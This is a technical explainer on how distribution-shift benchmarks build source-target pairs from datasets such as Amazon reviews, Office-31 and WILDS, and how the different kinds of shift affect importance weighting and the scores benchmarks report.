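# Evaluating classifiers under distribution shift with source-target pairs: how benchmarks build the pairs and combine the scores

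## What a source-target pair measures

A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes, but people often apply it to data unlike those examples. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. They measure its effect with source-target pairs, training the classifier on one set of data (the source) and testing it on another (the target).

A classifier might learn from Amazon book reviews whether a review is positive or negative, and then have to sort reviews of kitchen appliances. *Domain Adaptation with Coupled Subspaces* (Blitzer, Foster and Kakade, 2011) illustrates this case with phrases from both domains. Positive book reviews include phrases like "packed with fascinating info", and negative ones include "plot is very predictable". For kitchen appliances, the examples are "a breeze to clean up" and "leaking on my countertop", and the classifier can't learn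 from book reviews that leaking is negative. *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007), which introduced the Amazon data to this field, explains that the problem matters in practice because people express sentiment differently in different domains and labeling reviews for every domain is too expensive.

*Unsupervised and Interpretable Domain Adaptation to Rapidly Filter Tweets for Emergency Services* (2020) reports that logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, classifies 76.40% of kitchen reviews correctly after training on book reviews and 81.85% after training on electronics reviews. The test domain is the same in both cases, so the score depends on both the source and the target.

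A domain is a body of data collected under one set of conditions, such as reviews of books. Blitzer and colleagues treat each domain as a joint distribution P(x,y), where x is the input (here the text of a review) and y is the label. In a source-target pair, the source domain supplies the labelled training data and the target domain supplies the test data. The pair is ordered, and swapping the source and target can change the score. In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026), RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, reaches an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) of 0.829 when trained on IMDb film reviews and tested on hotel reviews, but 0.749 when trained on hotel reviews and tested on film reviews. Counting both directions, four product categories give twelve pairs, and *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) runs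 all twelve on the Amazon reviews.

The names of the source and target domains do not fully specify the test. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* counts a review as positive if it has more than three stars, while Blitzer and colleagues predict the number of stars. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 51 pairs from eight real datasets, sorts Amazon reviews into four rating classes. All three include books and kitchen appliances among their domains, but their scores are not comparable.

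### How the two domains can differ

Any joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x,y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

Each standard kind of shift is an assumption about which factor changes between source and target. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while P(y|x), the chance of each label given the input, stays the same. Under label shift, the class proportions P(y) change while P(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. Under concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input calls for a different label. The names vary, and Lalou and colleagues call label shift "target shift" and use "conditional shift" for a change in either conditional distribution.

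To illustrate the difference, suppose the classifier checks only whether a review contains the word "predictable". It labels the review negative if the word is there and positive otherwise, which is the best rule available on the source. The table gives invented counts per 1,000 reviews for the source and three possible targets.

| | Word present, negative | Word present, positive | Word absent, negative | Word absent, positive | Accuracy of the rule |
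|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (books) | 160 | 40 | 340 | 460 | 62.0% |
| Target, covariate shift | 32 | 8 | 408 | 552 | 58.4% |
| Target, label shift | 64 | 64 | 136 | 736 | 80.0% |
| Target, concept shift | 60 | 140 | 340 | 460 | 52.0% |

In the covariate-shift row, the word appears in 4% of kitchen reviews instead of 20%, but four out of five reviews that contain it are still negative. The share of negative reviews also falls from 50% to 44%, so a change in class proportions does not prove label shift.

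In the label-shift row, customers are happier, and negative reviews fall from 50% to 20%. The word "predictable" still appears in 32% of negative reviews and 8% of positive ones, but positive reviews are now so common that a review with the word is as likely to be positive as negative. In the concept-shift row, the word is exactly as frequent as before, but it now usually expresses praise instead of criticism, as when a cook calls an oven predictable.

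Real pairs can mix all of these kinds of shift, but how a dataset is built can remove one of them. According to *Projecting Embeddings for Domain Adaptation* (2018), the widely used labelled Amazon set has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews in each of its four categories. This balance fixes P(y) at one half in every category, so a pair built from the full set has no label shift, regardless of how ratings were distributed on Amazon.

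### Why source accuracy does not predict target accuracy

The usual way to evaluate a classifier is to test it on labelled data held back from training. In the example, accuracy on held-out book reviews would be 62% whether the true target accuracy is 58.4%, 80% or 52%, because it estimates performance on the source and doesn't depend on the target.

The RoBERTa results show the same thing with real reviews. Of the four models compared, the one trained on hotel reviews has the highest F1 on its own domain (0.967), and the one trained on Sentiment140, a set of tweets, has the lowest (0.856). On IMDb film reviews, the tweet-trained model scores 0.819 and the hotel-trained model 0.749, so choosing between them by source score would select the worse model for that target. A new domain does not always lower the score, as the IMDb-trained model scores 0.933 on IMDb and 0.938 on Amazon reviews.

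*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) shows that a classifier's target error is at most the sum of three terms: its source error, a distance between the two input distributions, and the average disagreement between the two domains' labelling rules. Held-out source data measure only the source error. Unlabelled target data help estimate the distance, and the paper replaces its initial distance measure with one that can be estimated from finite samples. Measuring the disagreement between the labelling rules requires target labels. Because the inequality gives only an upper bound, a large distance allows a large loss of accuracy but does not imply one.

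Covariate shift is the case in which source data can do more, because a short calculation then turns source error into target error. Write ℓ(h(x),y) for the loss of classifier h on one example, for instance 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The target risk R_T(h) is the expected loss on the target. With S for source and T for target, multiplying and dividing by the source distribution gives

R_T(h) = Σ P_T(x,y) ℓ(h(x),y) = Σ P_S(x,y) × [P_T(x,y) / P_S(x,y)] × ℓ(h(x),y)

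where the sum runs over all inputs and labels. Now factor the ratio in brackets into P_T(y|x) P_T(x) over P_S(y|x) P_S(x). Under covariate shift the two P(y|x) terms are equal and cancel, a step that *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) also sets out. What remains is the density ratio w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x), and so

R_T(h) = Σ P_S(x,y) w(x) ℓ(h(x),y)

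The target risk equals the source risk with each example weighted by how much more common its input is in the target. *Stratified Learning* (2021) traces this result to work by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000. Computing the weights requires unlabelled inputs from both domains but no target labels.

This holds for the invented reviews. Reviews with the word get weight 0.04/0.20 = 0.2, and reviews without it get 0.96/0.80 = 1.2. Per 1,000 source reviews, the rule makes 40 mistakes on reviews with the word and 340 on reviews without it. The weighted total is 8 + 408 = 416 mistakes per 1,000, an error of 41.6%, which matches the 58.4% accuracy in the table.

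The same calculation fails without warning on the concept-shift row. The inputs have not changed, so every weight is 1 and the calculation returns the source error of 38%, when the true error is 48%. On the label-shift row, it gives about 40% when the true error is 20%. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) notes that the right weights under label shift depend on the label alone. Here they are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for negative reviews and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for positive ones, which turn 340 and 40 mistakes into 136 and 64 and give the true error of exactly 20%. The correction therefore depends on assuming the right kind of shift, and *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) describes covariate shift and label shift as alternatives that a practitioner typically chooses between.

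The derivation also divides by P_S(x), so any input that can occur in the target must have some chance of occurring in the source. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) states this condition explicitly. The condition is hard to meet for the books-to-kitchen pair, because reweighting book reviews can't account for phrases that book reviewers never use. Even when the condition holds, a few very large weights can make the estimate unstable.

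### Three questions for one pair

So far, the classifier has been trained on the source and tested on the target without adaptation. Used this way, a pair measures robustness, or how well the classifier performs despite the shift. The 76.40% for books to kitchen is an incomplete measure of this, because kitchen reviews might be hard to classify even for a model trained on them. *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* (2015) therefore trains a second logistic regression on the target, and finds that its error rate differs from that of the source-trained one by up to 10% across the Amazon pairs.

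Researchers more often use pairs to study adaptation. An adaptation method receives labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, and tries to produce a better classifier for the target. Researchers measure the improvement by comparing its score with that of the unadapted classifier on the same pair, keeping the underlying model constant. In one set of results on books to kitchen, logistic regression gets 76.40%, while a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads the text in sequence, gets 84.45%. If researchers compared an adapted neural network with a plain linear model, they would credit adaptation with gains that come from the network.

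What a pair measures also depends on which target inputs the method sees during training. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* trains on 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews, then tests on a separate set of 3,000 to 6,000 target reviews. *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026) draws its unlabelled target examples from the same pool it uses for evaluation. The paper calls this standard practice and warns against reading the scores as performance on data unseen in training. A separate test set suits a developer who will adapt a classifier once and then use it on new inputs, while a shared pool suits someone with a fixed archive to label.

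Domain generalization is how well a model trained on several domains performs on one that the developer has never seen, even without labels. The source in each pair is therefore a group of domains. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) trains on three of the four Amazon categories and tests on the remaining one, which gives four results, compared with twelve for single sources. However, some of its models also train on the held-out category's 2,000 reviews with the labels removed. This is adaptation from several sources, so a high score for one of these models is no evidence of how it would perform on an unseen category. The benchmark by Lalou and colleagues uses only single sources, so it can measure robustness and adaptation but doesn't cover domain generalization.

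### The table behind the average

The full output of such a benchmark is a table with a row for each method and a column for each pair. The excerpt below, from the table published by Lalou and colleagues, covers MNIST and USPS, two collections of handwritten digits. CORAL matches the correlations among the source features to those among the target features. EntOT moves the source points towards the target points using a smoothed form of optimal transport, a technique for turning one distribution into another at the least total cost.

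| Accuracy | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted classifier | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| CORAL | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| EntOT | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Target-trained classifier | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

CORAL and EntOT have similar averages, but their results differ on the individual pairs. CORAL gains 0.08 in both directions, while EntOT gains 0.11 in one and nothing in the other.

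The full table has 22 rows, for 20 adaptation methods that work on ready-made features plus the unadapted and target-trained classifiers. With a column for each of the 51 pairs, it has 1,122 cells, though some are empty because a method exceeded the four-hour limit or could not handle more than two classes. Each filled cell is an average over five random splits of the data into training and test sets. The main results table averages the pairs within each dataset, which leaves 176 cells for the real data. Its last column gives each method's average rank.

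Lalou and colleagues print the pair-by-pair tables in an appendix, so readers can recover most of the detail that the headline figure leaves out. *ShiftBench*, a protocol for evaluating a trained classifier one subgroup at a time, argues that many benchmarks emphasise aggregate accuracy and seldom make confidence in each group's results their main result.

A table with a thousand cells has to be summarised before anyone can use it to choose a method. But a shop that has labelled book reviews and wants to classify kitchen reviews needs only the column for that pair, and the average over the other fifty pairs may mislead it. Developers choosing a software library's default method for data nobody has collected yet need to know how much results vary between pairs. Anyone who runs or judges an evaluation has to decide which parts of the table they can drop without changing the answer to their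 original question.

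## Splitting a real dataset into source and target domains

To get source-target pairs from an existing dataset, researchers group its examples by a variable and treat each group as a domain. The variable can be the product under review, the day of a recording or the camera that took a photograph. The kind of variable differs across most of the eight real datasets in Lalou and colleagues' benchmark, so the benchmark covers many of the common choices.

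| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | What separates the domains | Pairs | Classes | Examples per domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | Object in a photograph | Camera or website | 6 | 31 | 470 ± 350 |
| Office-Home | Object in an image | Image style | 12 | 65 | 3,897 ± 850 |
| MNIST/USPS | Handwritten digit | Collection | 2 | 10 | 3,000 and 10,000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Category of a message | Topic | 6 | 2 | 3,728 ± 174 |
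| Amazon Reviews | Star rating | Product category | 12 | 4 | 2,000 |
| Mushrooms | Poisonous or not | Stalk shape | 2 | 2 | 4,062 ± 546 |
| Phishing | Phishing page or legitimate one | Presence of an IP address | 2 | 2 | 5,527 ± 1,734 |
| BCI Competition IV | Imagined movement | Recording session | 9 | 4 | 288 |

The ± figures give the standard deviation between domains. When a dataset has only two domains, their sizes are the mean plus and minus this figure, so the Mushrooms domains have 4,608 and 3,516 examples. There are 51 pairs in total. Every dataset except BCI Competition IV and 20 Newsgroups contributes all ordered pairs of its domains, so three domains give six pairs and four give twelve.

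### Product categories and newsgroup topics

The four Amazon domains are books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira used the same categories in 2007, but with two classes instead of four, and they left out three-star reviews because their sentiment was ambiguous. A shop can't leave these out when it sorts its own reviews, so a classifier's accuracy on the 2007 set is probably higher than it would be on the shop's reviews. Lalou and colleagues also have 2,000 reviews per category, but they cite Amazon collections from 2013 and 2015 and report label shift, which the 2007 set can't have because its classes are balanced.

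Other papers split Amazon reviews by date or by reviewer. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) takes 300,000 reviews from seven of the 33 categories in a dataset of 571.54 million and divides them by date. Its models predict the rating as a number from 1 to 5. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in practice, divides Amazon reviews by reviewer, so nobody whose reviews are in the test set also has reviews in the training set.

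The 20 Newsgroups dataset holds about 20,000 messages from online discussion groups. Lalou and colleagues use four broad categories, which are computing, recreation, science and talk (mostly politics and religion). Their benchmark has six source-target pairs, each with two classes. There are six ways to choose two categories out of four, so this number fits a construction common in earlier work, where the two categories are the classes and the narrower newsgroups within them form the domains. Treating each category as a domain would give twelve ordered pairs instead. In the common construction, the source might contain messages about cars (recreation) and gun politics (talk), and the target might contain messages about hockey (recreation) and religion (talk). The classifier has to tell recreation from talk in both.

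This construction doesn't determine which newsgroups go in each domain. Recreation and talk have four newsgroups each, so putting two of each in the source and the rest in the target allows 6 × 6 = 36 ordered pairs, some harder than others. A classifier can carry over words like "team" and "season" when baseball is in the source and hockey is in the target, but not when both sports are in the target and the source's recreation newsgroups are about cars and motorcycles. Anyone publishing such a pair should list the newsgroups on each side, because "recreation against talk" does not identify it.

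### Recording sessions, devices and users

BCI Competition IV is a set of electrical brain recordings from nine people, taken with electrodes on the scalp while each person imagined moving the right hand, left hand, feet or tongue. The classifier has to tell which movement the person was imagining. Each person's first session is the source and their second is the target, which gives nine pairs. This matches the real problem of calibrating a brain-computer interface on one day and wanting it to work on another.

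Each pair uses the same person as source and target, so these pairs can't show whether a new user could skip calibration. Testing that requires pairs between different people, and the same recordings from nine people would give 9 × 8 = 72 of them. A good result on one type of pair is weak evidence about the other.

Sensor recordings have had fewer shared benchmarks than images and text. *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Del Grosso and colleagues, 2023) introduced seven new datasets of measurements over time to help fill this gap.

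Office-31 contains pictures of office objects from three sources: Amazon's website, an SLR camera and a webcam. The domains differ in more than the device, although Lalou and colleagues describe them as images from different devices. The website pictures usually show a single product on a plain background, while the camera pictures show objects in an office. The pairs between SLR camera and webcam come closest to changing only the device, because the dataset's creators photographed the same objects with both. This also makes these pairs easier, since the classifier has already seen the target objects in the source images.

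Phone data raise the same difficulty. Oshima, Ishizone and Higuchi (2024), in *Two Stages Domain Invariant Representation Learners Solve the Large Co-variate Shift*, use HHAR, a dataset of accelerometer readings from nine people and four phone models. The classifier has to recognise six activities, including walking, cycling and climbing stairs. The source is one person with one phone model, and the target is a different person with a different model. If accuracy falls, the cause could be the person, the phone or the combination. In another of their datasets, the classifier has to tell from household electricity readings whether anyone is at home, and both the house and the season change between source and target.

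Extra pairs can separate the factors. Suppose a classifier trained on Anna's readings from phone 1 gets 90% on held-out readings of the same kind. The results below are invented scores for that classifier on three targets.

| Target | What changes | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, phone 1 | Person | 84% | 6 |
| Anna, phone 2 | Phone | 80% | 10 |
| Ben, phone 2 | Both | 62% | 28 |

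Here the two changes together lower the score by 28 points, much more than the 16 points they lower it by separately. A developer who saw only the last row might spend months collecting data from more people when data from more phones would help more. Oshima and colleagues already have data for the first row, because their method uses unlabelled readings from the new person with the old phone as an intermediate domain during training. They could test the unadapted classifier on the same readings, with their labels, to measure how much of the loss comes from the change of person.

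### The value of a feature

Tabular datasets often lack a session or device to split on, so researchers divide them by the value of one column. Lalou and colleagues split a mushroom dataset by stalk shape (enlarging or tapering) and a phishing dataset by whether an IP address is present in the web page. Each group serves once as the source and once as the target, which gives two pairs per dataset.

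Such splits are easy to make and reproduce, but it's hard to think of a real situation where they would arise. A forager learning to recognise poisonous mushrooms has no reason to learn only from those with tapering stalks. The phishing split is a little more plausible, since a scammer could change the form of a page's address to get past a filter, but this justifies only one of the two directions. Results on these pairs can show whether a method works on an unfamiliar subgroup, but they are poor evidence of how much accuracy a deployed filter would lose.

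A feature can also define a realistic split. *TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) is a collection of prediction tasks on tabular data, one of which is to predict whether a patient will return to hospital. It splits the patients by where they were admitted from. A hospital could well develop a model on patients referred by doctors and later use it on patients who arrive through the emergency room.

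A feature split also requires deciding whether to keep the splitting column as an input. In Lalou and colleagues' benchmark, Mushrooms has 117 input features and Phishing has 30. These are the counts for the complete datasets (the 22 mushroom attributes become 117 yes-or-no columns), which suggests that the splitting column was kept. If so, it has one value throughout the source and never has that value in the target. A classifier can't learn anything from a constant column, so keeping it may do little harm to the unadapted classifier.

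Leaving the splitting column in the data is a bigger problem for methods that reweight the source. These methods need source and target to share inputs, a condition that *A One-step Approach to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Zhang, Yamane and colleagues, 2020) includes in its definition of covariate shift. With the column present, the domains share no inputs, so the density ratio is undefined for every target example. A method that estimates the ratio by learning to distinguish the domains can also separate them perfectly using this column alone. Removing the column avoids this, although other columns may still separate the domains almost as well.

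### Hospitals, places and dates

For many models, the first real shift comes when they are deployed in a new place. In Camelyon17, one of the WILDS datasets, the classifier has to detect tumours in images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, which stain and scan samples differently. Koh and colleagues use three hospitals for training, a fourth for choosing settings and a fifth for the final test. Their iWildCam dataset contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and its test set comes from cameras at new locations. Splits like these match a practical decision, such as whether to install the software in another hospital.

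Time is different from hospitals because it has a direction and no natural boundaries. The Yearbook dataset has 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, and the classifier predicts the sex recorded for each student. According to Holzinger and Colletti, an earlier benchmark called Wild-Time splits it once, at 1970. They instead cut the timeline into intervals. For each interval i, they train a model on all the data up to the end of i and test it on every interval j. The results form a matrix:

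M(i,j) = performance on interval j of the model trained on intervals 1 to i

Entries with j greater than i measure performance on future data, and ten intervals would give 45 of them. For these entries, Holzinger and Colletti test on all the data from interval j, since the model was not trained on any of it. When j is at most i, they test on the 30% of each interval that they held out from training. These entries do not measure transfer from the future to the past, because the training data include data from interval j.

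The matrix shows how much the position of the cut matters. The two larger convolutional networks average about 92.8% on the latest period in their training data and about 79% on later ones, and every model is close to chance at the widest time gaps. A single cut at 1970 puts portraits from 1971 and 2013 into one score, so the result depends on how many portraits come from each year. The source also grows with every step. A model trained through 1980 has both newer data and more data than one trained through 1950, and either could explain a difference between their rows. Training each model on the same number of portraits would separate the two effects.

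### Shifts built to order

The splits so far are natural, meaning that the difference between domains was already in the data. The builder doesn't control the type or strength of the shift in a natural split. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* that the type of shift can be unknown and that several types can be present together. Constructed splits let the builder control the shift, but they are usually less realistic.

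The simplest construction is biased resampling. The builder starts with one pool of labelled data, draws the target at random, and keeps each remaining example for the source with a probability s(x) that depends on its input x. This produces covariate shift, because the selection ignores the label. If c is the average of s(x) over the pool, then

P_S(x) = s(x) P(x) / c and P_T(x) = P(x), so w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x) = c / s(x)

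Suppose 20% of the reviews in a pool are long, and the builder keeps long reviews for the source with probability 0.9 and short ones with probability 0.1. The expected fraction of the pool kept is c = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and about 69% of the source reviews are long. The correct weights are 0.26/0.9 ≈ 0.29 for long reviews and 0.26/0.1 = 2.6 for short ones. A researcher can check a method's estimates against these weights, which isn't possible with a natural split because the correct weights are unknown.

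The kind of shift depends on which variable the builder uses to select examples. Selecting by label instead of input produces label shift. Selecting by something the classifier never sees, such as the reviewer's age, may produce neither covariate shift nor label shift. If s(x) is zero for some inputs, the source and target no longer cover the same inputs.

A stronger shift is also harder to estimate. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. In the review example it is about 0.5. Kitazawa (2024), in *α-Divergence Loss Function for Neural Density Ratio Estimation*, cites a result that, for a common family of KL estimators with many samples, the sample size times the estimator's variance is at least e^KL − 1. Bringing the variance down to 1 therefore takes at least roughly 150 examples when the divergence is 5, and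 22,000 when it is 10. In Kitazawa's experiments, the errors in the estimated density ratios also became much larger as the divergence grew, with both loss functions compared. If a builder makes the bias too strong, the benchmark mostly tests whether the weights can be estimated at all from that much data.

In a harsher construction, the builder searches for the split across which a classifier generalises worst. They pick a direction v in the feature space, compute the projection v·x for every example, and put the lower half in the source and the upper half in the target. They then train a classifier on the source, record its error on the target, and repeat this with other directions, keeping the one with the highest error. The split still depends only on the input, so the probability of each label given the input does not change. But the halves don't overlap, so reweighting can't help and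 the classifier has to extrapolate.

When a builder searches, say, 200 directions for the one with the highest error, that direction ranks worst partly by chance, so its error will look too high unless the builder measures it again on fresh data. The split is also specific to the classifier used in the search. A direction that causes large errors in logistic regression may hardly affect a decision tree, so comparing the two on that split would be unfair to logistic regression. Used carefully, such a split is a stress test, but it does not estimate how often failures of this size occur.

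A benchmark builder can also mix two datasets in graded proportions, for example by training on MNIST digits and testing on sets with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of USPS digits. In the tables by Lalou and colleagues, the MNIST-trained classifier scores 0.96 on MNIST and 0.66 on USPS, so on a half-and-half mixture it would score 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.81. A fixed classifier's accuracy always changes linearly with the proportions, so the intermediate mixtures add no information. Mixtures are more useful for studying adaptation methods, which train on the unlabelled mixture and may improve or fail at some proportions.

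Changing the inputs directly can also produce graded shifts. Oshima and colleagues use an artificial dataset whose two classes form interlocking half-moons, and rotate it to make the target. The unadapted classifier's accuracy falls from 0.775 at 30 degrees to 0.339 at 70 degrees, while a classifier trained on the target stays at 1. They present this as covariate shift, but an accuracy below one half on two classes suggests that many positions now belong to the other class, which would be concept shift.

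Lalou and colleagues use both approaches. They add four simulated datasets with known shifts to test whether each method works on the shift it was designed for, but they count only the real data towards the 51 pairs.

### Which pairs to run

Running every ordered pair prevents the builder from picking favourable ones, but n domains produce n(n − 1) pairs. If each of the nine people in the phone data used all four models, there would be 36 combinations of person and phone and 1,260 ordered pairs. Even if both the person and the phone have to change, 864 remain. Oshima and colleagues draw 16 at random, which is less than 2%. A random draw is a sound way to save computing time if it happens before anyone sees the results.

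Choosing pairs for their difficulty is riskier because it can decide which method wins. Researchers understandably want hard pairs, since an adaptation method can't show much on a pair where the unadapted classifier already does well. Oshima and colleagues compare two ways of using an intermediate domain on the rotated half-moons. Their new two-stage method learns from the source, intermediate and target data at once, while their older step-by-step method adapts to the intermediate domain first and then to the target.

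| Rotation of the target | Two-stage | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 0.868 | 0.919 |
| 40 degrees | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| 50 degrees | 0.805 | 0.830 |
| 60 degrees | 0.834 | 0.813 |
| 70 degrees | 0.774 | 0.700 |
| Mean | 0.830 | 0.828 |

The two methods score almost the same over all five angles, but the step-by-step method leads by 0.876 to 0.847 on the first three, and the two-stage method leads by 0.804 to 0.757 on the last two. The published table includes all five angles, so readers can see where the order changes, which they could not have seen in a benchmark limited to "challenging" pairs.

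The direction of a pair can have a similar effect. Oshima and colleagues train on monochrome MNIST digits and test on coloured house numbers from street photographs. They chose this direction because an established adaptation method had reached no more than 25% on it, and they mention that the same method worked in the reverse direction. Both directions are legitimate tests, but a paper that reports only one should explain the choice.

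Selecting pairs by their measured difficulty can also bias the results, because the measurements are noisy. Lalou and colleagues count a pair as an adaptation problem when training on the target instead of the source raises accuracy by more than three points, and only three of the twelve Amazon pairs qualify. Some of these may have qualified because the unadapted classifier happened to score low on the particular test reviews. Its score would then tend to rise in a new run. If a researcher kept only these three pairs and compared an adaptation method's new score with the old unadapted score, part of the apparent gain would have occurred without adaptation. It's safer to select pairs on one random split of the data and measure performance on another. Reporting the excluded pairs as well would show whether the method lowers accuracy where there was little to gain from adaptation.

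The builder also has to decide how many domains to put in the source. The hospital split in WILDS uses three because a developer would normally train on all the hospitals available. Combining domains makes the training data more varied, but if the score is poor, readers can't tell which domain was unhelpful. Single-domain sources suit a benchmark that is meant to show how the outcome depends on the pair.

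Some applications have one source and a series of targets, as when a self-driving car passes through changing weather. Nguyen, Qiao and Peng (2024), in *Adaptive Cascading Network for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, train a model on one labelled source and then let it adapt to unlabelled targets T1, T2 and so on, which arrive in small batches. The score on T3 therefore depends on how the model adapted to T1 and T2. Nguyen and colleagues measure the effect of earlier targets with forward transfer. For each target after the first, they take the accuracy of the model that has adapted to every target up to and including that one, and subtract the accuracy of a model that has adapted to that target alone. If the first model gets 75% on T3 and the second gets 70%, adapting to the earlier targets raised accuracy by 5 points. Four targets can arrive in 24 orders, so a result for one order can't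 be assumed to hold for the others.

### Classes, sizes and features

Nearly all of these evaluations assume that source and target have the same classes. Where the original datasets have different classes, the builder usually keeps only the shared ones or merges narrow classes into broader ones, as in 20 Newsgroups. This makes accuracy well defined but removes a difficulty that real users face. Holzinger and Colletti reduce the 176 subject categories of the arXiv collection of scientific papers to seven and keep only papers that belong to at least one of them. A classifier in use from 2000 to 2025 would also have had to handle papers that fit none of its categories.

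When two domains differ in size, the two transfer directions between them can look more different than they are. One of the two digit collections in Lalou and colleagues' benchmark has 3,000 examples and the other has 10,000, so swapping source and target also changes the amount of training data by more than a factor of three. Drawing equally large samples from both would rule out size as an explanation. Domain size also limits the precision of the scores. Lalou and colleagues hold back 20% of each domain for testing, which is 400 reviews for each Amazon category but only about 58 recordings for each brain-recording session.

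Published dataset sizes are worth checking before use. The full Office-31 dataset has 2,817 website pictures, 498 SLR photographs and 795 webcam images, an average of 1,370 per domain. The benchmark's figure of 470 ± 350 instead matches a well-known ten-class subset, which has 958, 157 and 295 images in the same three domains. The size column may therefore describe the subset, although the class column lists 31 classes.

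The last choice is how to turn the raw data into features. Lalou and colleagues pass photographs through pretrained image networks and text through a language model, then compress the output to 50 or 100 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. For the digits, they apply PCA to the raw pixels. How far apart two domains seem depends heavily on the features. Averaged over the two digit pairs, the gap between the target-trained and unadapted classifiers is 0.42 with the PCA features, but 0.13 when they train a convolutional network on the images instead.

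Preprocessing can also leak information about the target into training. Fitting PCA on source and target together is reasonable for an adaptation method, but not in a test of robustness. Pretrained models can cause the same problem when data is split by date. Holzinger and Colletti's classifiers for arXiv papers all build on pretrained language models, most of them on RoBERTa, from 2019. A classifier "trained up to 2005" uses features from a model trained on much later text. Most of these classifiers lose only about three points on future papers, which Holzinger and Colletti attribute to the pretrained models' exposure to later vocabulary. To test how a system from 2005 would have performed on later papers, they would need a language model trained only on text from before that year.

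## Checking which kind of shift a pair contains

Splitting reviews by product category gives two domains, but it doesn't determine which probabilities differ between them. Kitchen reviewers may use different words from book reviewers, complain less often, or use the same words with different meanings. Benchmark builders can run every check below to find out which, because they have the target labels and only hide them from the methods being tested. Most users don't have these labels, so they are largely limited to comparing inputs.

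### Class proportions

The easiest check is to count the classes in each domain. With 2,000 reviews per domain, the difference between two proportions near one half has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. A fall from 50% negative reviews to 44%, as in the covariate-shift row of the invented reviews, would be too large to explain by chance.

Since covariate shift can also change the class proportions, the builder should next compare inputs within each class. In the invented source, the word "predictable" appears in 32% of negative reviews. The share is the same in the label-shift target but falls to about 7% (32 of 440) in the covariate-shift target, which rules out label shift for that pair.

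Without target labels, the class proportions have to come from an estimate, a task that researchers call quantification. The simplest method is to run the classifier on the target and count its predictions. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, explain that this count inherits the classifier's bias. The rule in the example labels only 20% of source reviews negative, when 50% are. A common correction uses the rule's error rates on the source, where it labels 32% of negative reviews and 8% of positive ones as negative. If a share p of the target reviews is negative and the shift is label shift, the share that the rule labels negative should be

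0.32p + 0.08(1 − p) = 0.08 + 0.24p

On the label-shift target, the rule labels 12.8% of reviews negative, which gives the correct p of 20%. On the covariate-shift target, it labels 4% negative, which gives an impossible p of −17%, so the builder learns that the assumption is wrong. On the concept-shift target, the estimate is 50% when the true value is 40%, and the builder has no sign of the error. González and colleagues found the same weakness in experiments with six quantification methods. Many that work well under label shift fail under other shifts, and none worked well under every kind they simulated.

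### Telling source inputs from target inputs

Unlabelled data are enough to test whether P(x) changed. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) pool equal numbers of inputs from the two domains, mark each input with its domain, and split the shuffled pool into a training part and a test part. They then train a classifier to predict the domain and record its accuracy on the test part. If the two input distributions are equal, the classifier can do no better than chance, and its accuracy on n test inputs is roughly normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). An accuracy that would be improbably high under that distribution is evidence that P(x) changed.

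Two Amazon categories of 2,000 reviews each make a pool of 4,000. Holding out half for testing leaves n = 2,000, and the domain classifier's accuracy must exceed 51.8% to show a shift at the usual 5% significance level. Two brain-recording sessions of 288 recordings each leave n = 288 and a threshold of 54.8%. An accuracy of 53% is therefore good evidence of a shift in the reviews but not in the recordings. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the test's power, a domain classifier whose true accuracy is 53% would detect the shift about 85% of the time with the reviews and 27% of the time with the recordings, so a negative result on a small dataset is weak evidence that there is no shift.

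*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists two reasons for the low power: inputs used for training can't count towards the test result, and accuracy can only change in discrete steps. Accuracy can also mislead when the domains differ in size. With 3,000 digits from one collection and 10,000 from the other, always guessing the larger collection gives 77% accuracy, so the builder should balance the pool before comparing accuracy with 50%.

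Book and kitchen reviews are so easy to tell apart that the test will almost always detect a shift. The test is more useful for two sessions with the same person, or for two cameras pointed at the same objects. Checking which features the domain classifier relies on also helps. If one column is enough to tell the domains apart, the builder may have left in the splitting variable or processed the two domains differently.

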